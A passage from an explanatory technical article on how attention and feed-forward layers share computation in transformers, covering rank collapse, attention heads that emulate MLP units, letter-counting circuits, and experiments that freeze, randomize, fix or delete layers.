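| Addition, Llama-3-8B | Last position | Blocks 18 to 32 | Feed-forward, by inference |
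| Classifying goals, Qwen3-4B | Last position | Blocks 21 to 30 of 36 | Attention |
| Choosing investments, Qwen3-4B | All positions | Blocks 21 to 35 of 36 | Attention |
| False context, building named | Name | Early to middle blocks | Attention, acting through feed-forward layers |
| False context, building pictured | Picture | Early to middle blocks | Feed-forward |

Feed-forward layers tend to matter most at the words or picture that identify the subject, and attention matters most when information reaches the last position. The design of the prompt pairs partly guarantees this. In most of these experiments, the two prompts end in the same words, so the residual stream at the last position starts out identical in both runs. The model can give different answers only if at least one attention layer carries information from the changed tokens to that position. At a changed name, the embeddings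 already differ, so the feed-forward layers can respond to the difference without attention.

The design doesn't determine how large the effects are or how deep in the network they occur. Llama-3-8B passed the numbers to the last position mostly in one block, but it could have done so over many. In GPT-2 XL, the feed-forward effect at the subject's last token was four times the attention effect, but the gap could have been smaller, since attention has to combine the pieces of a name like *Space Needle*.

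Changing a different part of the prompt would change which layers appear to contribute. Suppose one prompt asks for the Space Needle's city and the other for its architect, and both begin with *The Space Needle*. Each position in these models cannot draw on later ones, so the model computes the same activations at *Space Needle* in both runs. Swapping the feed-forward outputs there would have no effect, even if the model needed those layers to answer both questions.

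## Theory and training experiments with one kind of layer missing or frozen

Deleting layers and swapping activations test a model that is already trained, so they can't show whether other weights would have divided the work differently between the two kinds of layer. Mathematical proofs can show what each kind of layer could compute with any choice of weights. In training experiments, researchers can freeze or replace one kind of layer and let the rest of the model adapt.

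### Rank collapse in networks made only of attention

An attention head outputs weighted averages of vectors from different positions, so a deep stack of attention layers might make the vectors at all positions alike. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that this happens very quickly as layers are added in a network with no residual connections or feed-forward layers.

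To measure how different the positions are, they subtract from every position's vector the single vector that fits them all best. Let $r_0$ be the size of what remains at the input and $r_L$ its size after $L$ attention layers. Then

$$r_L \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\; r_0^{\,3^L}, \qquad c = \frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads per layer and $\beta$ is an upper limit on the size of the weights. If $c = 1$ and $r_0 = 0.5$, the differences are at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.0000000075 after three. A fixed shrinking factor per layer would give exponential decay. Here the exponent itself grows exponentially, which is why the paper calls the collapse doubly exponential. In the limit all positions hold the same vector, and a matrix with identical rows has rank 1, hence the name "rank collapse".

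The power of three comes from how attention computes its weights. Each vector can be written as a part that all positions share plus its own deviation. The shared part either affects every position's attention weights in the same way or raises all of a position's scores equally, which the softmax cancels. Two positions' weights can therefore differ only through a product of two deviations, one in the query and one in the key. The head then applies these weights to vectors that differ only by a deviation, so each layer multiplies three small deviations together.

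Real transformers have residual connections, which the collapse result assumes are absent. These connections carry each position's own vector forward, so the differences between positions can survive any number of layers. In the simplest case, if the value matrices in every attention layer are zero, the residual stream never changes. This proves only that collapse is avoidable, since other weights could still make the positions more alike.

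Feed-forward layers have a weaker effect in the theory. Adding them without residual connections multiplies $c$ by $\lambda$, a limit on how much a feed-forward layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. A large $\lambda$ slows the collapse or makes the bound too loose to guarantee one, but the collapse still happens when $\lambda$ is small.

Dong and colleagues also removed the residual connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet. The vectors at different positions quickly became alike, and keeping the feed-forward layers didn't seem to help. They caution that this is limited evidence, because the feed-forward layers were receiving inputs unlike any they had received in training. In a smaller experiment that avoids this problem, they trained a one-block model to trace two arcs of a circle, then applied it repeatedly to its own output. With neither residual connections nor feed-forward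 layers, the two traces converged. Adding either one slowed or stopped the convergence.

The theorem covers attention in which every position can attend to every other, as in BERT. In a model that predicts the next token, the first position can attend only to itself, so the proof doesn't directly apply. The theorem also describes a tendency that trained attention layers can overcome. In Eliasof's measurements, attention raised the effective rank at the bottleneck and feed-forward layers lowered it. Rank collapse is therefore a good reason to keep residual connections, but it doesn't show that real models need feed-forward layers to keep positions distinct.

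### Attention heads that imitate feed-forward units

*Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) proves that attention heads can exactly reproduce a feed-forward layer whose activation function is SiLU, defined as $\mathrm{SiLU}(s) = s\,\sigma(s)$ with $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Each unit in such a layer computes $s = w_u \cdot z$ from the stream and adds $\mathrm{SiLU}(s)\,c_u$ to it.

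To copy this unit with a head, one adds a special bias token to the text and lets each position attend only to itself and to that token. The head's query and key matrices give the position itself a score of 0 and the bias token a score of $-s$. The softmax turns these scores into the weights

$$\frac{e^0}{e^0 + e^{-s}} = \sigma(s) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{e^{-s}}{e^0 + e^{-s}} = \sigma(-s)$$

The value and output matrices turn the position's own vector into $s\,c_u$ and the bias token's vector into zero. The head therefore writes

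$$\sigma(s)\cdot s\,c_u + \sigma(-s)\cdot 0 = \mathrm{SiLU}(s)\,c_u$$

which is exactly what the unit writes. For $s = 2$, the position puts a weight of 0.88 on itself and the head writes $1.76\,c_u$. For $s = -2$, most of the weight goes to the bias token, and the head writes only $-0.24\,c_u$. Attention to the bias token works as an off switch.

Repeating this for every unit turns a transformer into one made only of attention layers. The construction also approximates GELU, GPT-2's activation function, to within about 0.02. It doesn't cover the gated SwiGLU layers used in many recent models.

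This construction is impractical because each layer of GPT-3 has 96 heads and would need 49,152 more, one for each feed-forward unit. Huben and Morris show how to write the unusual attention restriction into the weights, but for GPT-2 this would take numbers above a billion. The construction also depends on residual connections. The heads output nothing at the bias token's position, so without these connections the token would be erased after one layer. This is consistent with rank collapse, which affects attention-only networks that lack residual connections.

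A simpler result in the same paper applies to ordinary heads. If each position attends only to itself, the head multiplies each vector by its value and output matrices without combining information from different positions. Every head applies this same linear transformation to the information it moves.

Attention layers can also memorize, though researchers often assign memorization to feed-forward layers. *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions on the inputs, a single attention layer can memorize a number of examples proportional to its number of heads. In *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024), the accuracy of an attention-only model on memorized associations rose linearly with its parameter count. Accuracy scaled differently in a model with one attention head and a feed-forward layer.

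A trained model may use both routes at once. Shin and Matzinger (2025), in *Is logical analysis performed by transformers taking place in self-attention*, studied a one-block model in which each token belongs to one of ten categories. The model must output a number that depends on the categories of the current token and the one before it, so it needs a table of 100 answers. Shin and Matzinger worked out by hand where the model could store this table.

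In one design, attention copies the previous token's category to the current position at double strength. If the previous category is 3 and the current one is 2, the feed-forward layer receives two parts of category 3 and one part of category 2. The layer has 100 units, one for each ordered pair of categories, and the matching unit outputs the answer. In another design, the query and key matrices contain the table, so the attention score between two tokens is the answer for their categories. A fixed step then keeps only the score for the neighbouring token.

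Shin and Matzinger then trained models on the task. Models pushed towards the copying design made much smaller errors than those pushed towards the table in the attention scores. The model pushed towards neither did best, by combining the attention table with a compact version of the copying design. The attention layer had no softmax, which makes it easier to use scores as answers, so ordinary models may rely less on the attention table.

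Only attention layers can bring in information from other positions. These results show that either kind of layer can then compare, transform or memorize that information, so a layer's function can't be inferred from its type alone.

### Two ways to count letters

In a counting task, small changes in a model's design can change how much each kind of layer contributes. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2025), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, had one-block models count how often each letter in a sequence occurs. For A, B, D, D, B, B, the correct output is 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. Their main experiments used 10-letter sequences and a 32-letter alphabet. They varied the embedding size and the number of units in the feed-forward layer.

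Suppose a sequence of ten letters contains three Bs, and the 32 embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The model can count the Bs in two ways.

In relation-based counting, attention compares the letters. A start token precedes the sequence, and its embedding is the sum of all 32 letter embeddings. Without a softmax, attention at one of the Bs can give a weight of 1 to each B and to the start token, and 0 to every other letter. The stream at that position then contains the original B, three copies of B added by attention, and the start token. A single feed-forward unit computes the dot product of this stream with the start token's embedding, which is 1 + 3 + 32 = 36. The result would be 34 for a letter that occurs once and 35 for one that occurs twice, so subtracting 33 gives the count.

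In inventory-based counting, attention gives every position the same weight, 0.1, without comparing letters. At one of the Bs, the stream then holds 1.3 parts of B (1 from the original letter and 0.3 from the average) and at most 0.7 parts of any other letter. The feed-forward layer has one unit for each letter of the alphabet. Each unit subtracts 1 from the amount of its letter and outputs zero if the result is negative. Only the B unit stays active, at 0.3, and multiplying this by ten gives the count.

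| | Relation-based | Inventory-based |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Compares letters | Averages all letters equally |
| Feed-forward layer | Reads off the count | Recognizes the letter and reads off its count |
| Feed-forward units needed | 1 | 32 |

Trained models broadly followed this division. With a start token and a softmax, a model with two feed-forward units and 45-dimensional embeddings reached 99.9 percent accuracy. Without the start token, models with ordinary softmax attention came close to 100 percent only when both the embedding size and the number of feed-forward units reached about 32. The softmax makes the attention weights sum to 1, so a component that all letters share has the same total strength whatever the counts are. When a start token is added, its weight can vary with the count, so attention can do the comparison instead of the feed-forward layer.

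Embedding size matters because fewer than 32 dimensions can't hold 32 directions at right angles, so some of each letter's count leaks into the others. The model can tolerate small errors because counts are whole numbers, and extra feed-forward units help control those errors. For attention without a softmax, Behrens and colleagues built a solution with 32 feed-forward units and 12 dimensions. By their calculation, the corresponding design with one unit needs at least 30 dimensions.

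A model with enough capacity for both methods may use either, or a mixture, and Behrens and colleagues couldn't always tell which. Two models that answer equally well could therefore rely on attention and feed-forward layers in different proportions. The models studied are far simpler than language models, with one attention head and no information about word order, though versions with two blocks behaved similarly.

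### Which tasks survive random attention

Translation researchers had already trained models with attention or feed-forward weights frozen at random values, and others with feed-forward layers removed or shared between blocks. Dong, Noci and colleagues extended this approach to next-token models and a wider range of tasks in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025), previously titled *Attention Retrieves, MLP Memorizes*. They compared a standard Llama-style transformer with three variants, tuning the training settings separately for each task.

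The first variant keeps the query and key matrices at their random starting values. Its attention patterns still depend on the text, because the matrices act on vectors that the trained parts of the model can change. The second variant, called MixiT, uses a random mixing pattern that is the same for every input, but its value matrices still train. The third keeps the feed-forward layers at random values and trains everything else.

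The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The paper doesn't report the third variant on every task.

| Task | Standard | Random queries and keys | Random fixed patterns | Random feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a key among up to 30 pairs | 100 | 97.0 | 11.2 | 100 |
| Follow a chain of repeated tokens | 100.0 | 96.7 | 48.6 | 99.9 |
| Add two ten-digit numbers | 98.6 | 100 | 100 | – |
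| Add numbers modulo 599 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| Check whether parentheses balance | 95.8 | 97.4 | 96.2 | – |
| Classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative | 90.6 | 90.9 | 92.6 | – |
| Memorize 262,144 random pairs | 100 | 69 | 67 | 19 |

The first two tasks need attention that responds to the input. In the chain task, for example, the model reads *a d c a d a* and has to find that *a* was last followed by *d*, and *d* by *c*. The relevant positions change with every sequence, so a fixed attention pattern can't find them. In the addition task, the digits to be combined are always at the same positions, and a feed-forward layer can learn to use whatever mixture a fixed pattern delivers. The review task depends mostly on which words occur, so a rough mixture is enough. More heads gave the model more random mixtures, which improved its accuracy on addition and parentheses but not on reviews.

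Random query and key matrices did surprisingly little harm to retrieval, though it got worse sooner than in the standard model as the number of pairs grew. Dong and colleagues found that the model still formed an induction head, a pair of heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. The trained embeddings and value matrices had apparently arranged the vectors so that random comparisons gave useful patterns. They also prove that one block with random queries and keys can approximate any continuous function of a sequence in which each output depends only on the current and earlier tokens.

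The paper describes the model with random queries and keys as close to the standard one on ordinary text. It compares them by the logarithm of perplexity, which makes the gap look smaller than perplexity itself would.

| Text | Standard | Random queries and keys | Random fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, log perplexity | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Educational web pages, log perplexity | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

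Random queries and keys raise perplexity by about 34 percent on Wikipedia and 12 percent on web pages. Random fixed attention patterns raise it to between 2.6 and 2.8 times the standard level. Language modelling therefore needs attention patterns that depend on the text, and it works better when the model learns how to compute them.

The memorization results support half of the paper's old title. Freezing the feed-forward layers reduces memorization the most, and the drop in trainable parameters explains only part of this. The model with frozen feed-forward layers has about half as many trainable parameters as the standard model, but it also stores less in each one, 1.13 bits compared with 2.98. Freezing the query and key matrices removes only 8 percent of the trainable parameters but still lowers accuracy from 100 to 69 percent. Dong and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers do most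 of the memorizing but that the two kinds of layer work together. Because the standard model reached 100 percent accuracy, it may have been able to memorize more pairs, so the benefit of trainable attention could be larger than the measured difference.

A model can also do well with random attention because ordinary training would not have made good use of attention anyway. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) found that freezing attention at random values made little difference to models trained from scratch on labelled sequences. The exception was Pathfinder, a visual task, and freezing improved results on the image dataset CIFAR-10. The paper attributes the small difference to training on labels alone, which had barely taught the attention layers to combine information. A model that does well on a task with frozen attention might therefore do better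 with properly trained attention.

### Replacing heads with constant patterns

In 2022, Hassid and colleagues replaced the attention patterns of BERT-style pretrained encoders with constant ones, averaged over a reference collection of texts. According to Dong, Noci and colleagues, versions built without reference texts performed poorly. The average pattern evidently contains something useful, such as a preference for nearby tokens.

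In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) tried this in models that predict the next token, and varied when they made the replacement. Their main model has 124 million parameters and 144 heads. Partway through training, they measured every head's attention pattern on 32 texts, picked the quarter of heads whose patterns varied least, and fixed each of those patterns at roughly its average. Those heads' value and output matrices kept training, along with the rest of the model.

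| When the heads were fixed | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| After 25 to 60 percent of training | 0.66 to 0.72% |
| After 75 percent of training | 0.94% |
| After the end of training | 8.17% |

Fixing a quarter of the heads raises perplexity more than eleven times as much after training as it does halfway through. Testing only the finished model would therefore overstate how much its predictions depend on these 36 heads responding to the text, because the other heads and the feed-forward layers can mostly compensate if they have time to adjust. The result also held in a larger model with 1 billion parameters, where fixing a quarter of the heads midway raised perplexity by 0.51 percent.

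The chosen heads were mostly in the earlier layers and spread their attention widely. They put 19 percent of it on the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 41 percent for other heads at similar depths. When Li and colleagues fixed half of the heads in the smaller model, perplexity rose by 2.5 percent if they chose the least variable heads and by 3.6 percent if they chose heads at random.

Removing the least variable half of the heads entirely raised perplexity by 3.0 percent, compared with 2.5 percent when their patterns were made constant. For these heads, losing the ability to respond to the text therefore accounts for at most 2.5 percentage points of the increase, and losing the fixed mixing of tokens adds only another 0.5. Choosing heads to remove by their estimated effect on the loss did better than using constant patterns in some of the small-model comparisons, so heads with steady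 patterns, though easy to replace with constants, aren't necessarily the least useful.

Constant patterns even helped with one kind of retrieval. After further training on sequences with 8 key-value pairs, Li and colleagues tested the small models on 64 pairs in a sequence of the same length. The model with constant heads found 54 percent of the values, compared with 26 to 29 percent for ordinary attention and for models with heads removed. The advantage didn't extend to longer sequences, where the models with removed heads did better. These results don't conflict with the collapse of retrieval in MixiT, where every pattern was random and fixed, because most heads here could still respond to the text.

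### Deleting a layer and training without it

As with the document-search models, deletion shows what a trained model relies on, while retraining shows what its architecture needs. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) found that the two methods can give opposite results for the same task in models with a single block. One task is to add 7 to a three-digit number, writing one digit at a time and carrying where necessary.

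They changed only the feed-forward layer. Besides the usual design, they tested a mixture of experts, which divides the layer into four smaller networks and sends each token through one of them. The total number of parameters stays about the same, but each token uses only a quarter of them. All the models in the table solved the task perfectly, and the last two columns show the percentage of correct digits after deletion.

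| Feed-forward design | Without attention | Without the feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.3 | 11.9 |
| Standard, a quarter as wide | 19.8 | 23.7 |
| Four experts, learned choice of expert | 16.8 | 44.3 |
| Four experts, random choice of expert | 15.8 | 49.1 |

Without its feed-forward layer, the standard model predicts digits at about chance accuracy, while the model with four experts still gets almost half of the digits right using attention alone. Direct logit attribution shows a similar difference. Attention supplies about 60 percent of the correct token's logit in the model with experts and 40 percent in the standard model. The attention layer has the same design in both models, but it contributes more in the model with experts because each token has less feed-forward capacity available and training moved some of the computation to attention.

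Reducing the width accounts for about a third of the change, and dividing the layer into experts accounts for most of the rest. Learning which expert to use makes no clear difference, since the gap between 44.3 and 49.1 percent is well within the variation between training runs. Sending each token through two experts instead of one brought the accuracy without the feed-forward layer back down to 18.7 percent.

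When Smithline and Mascioli froze attention at random values and trained the rest of the model, the feed-forward layer still learned the addition task perfectly, even with its smaller experts. The model with experts thus uses attention for work that its feed-forward layer could have done.

Their second example is the letter-counting task of Behrens and colleagues. A model can learn to count with either its attention frozen at random values or its feed-forward layer frozen, so retraining experiments show that neither layer needs to learn if the other does. But when both are trained together, deleting the feed-forward layer reduces accuracy almost to chance, with or without experts, because the two layers have learned complementary roles and can't replace each other.

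Freezing a layer removes less than leaving it out. A random feed-forward layer still applies a nonlinear function to each position, and random attention still brings in information from other positions. Earlier or later layers can learn to use both. The counting result shows that one layer's weights don't have to be trained, but a model with no attention couldn't count letters at other positions. Similarly, MixiT's perfect scores on addition show that the model can do without learned attention patterns, but it still mixes information between positions.

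Which test to use depends on the decision. Someone who wants to shrink a finished model without further training needs to know which parts it relies on now, so a figure like Li and colleagues' 8.17 percent is relevant. Someone designing a new model can use the 0.7 percent, because the rest of the network can adapt during training.
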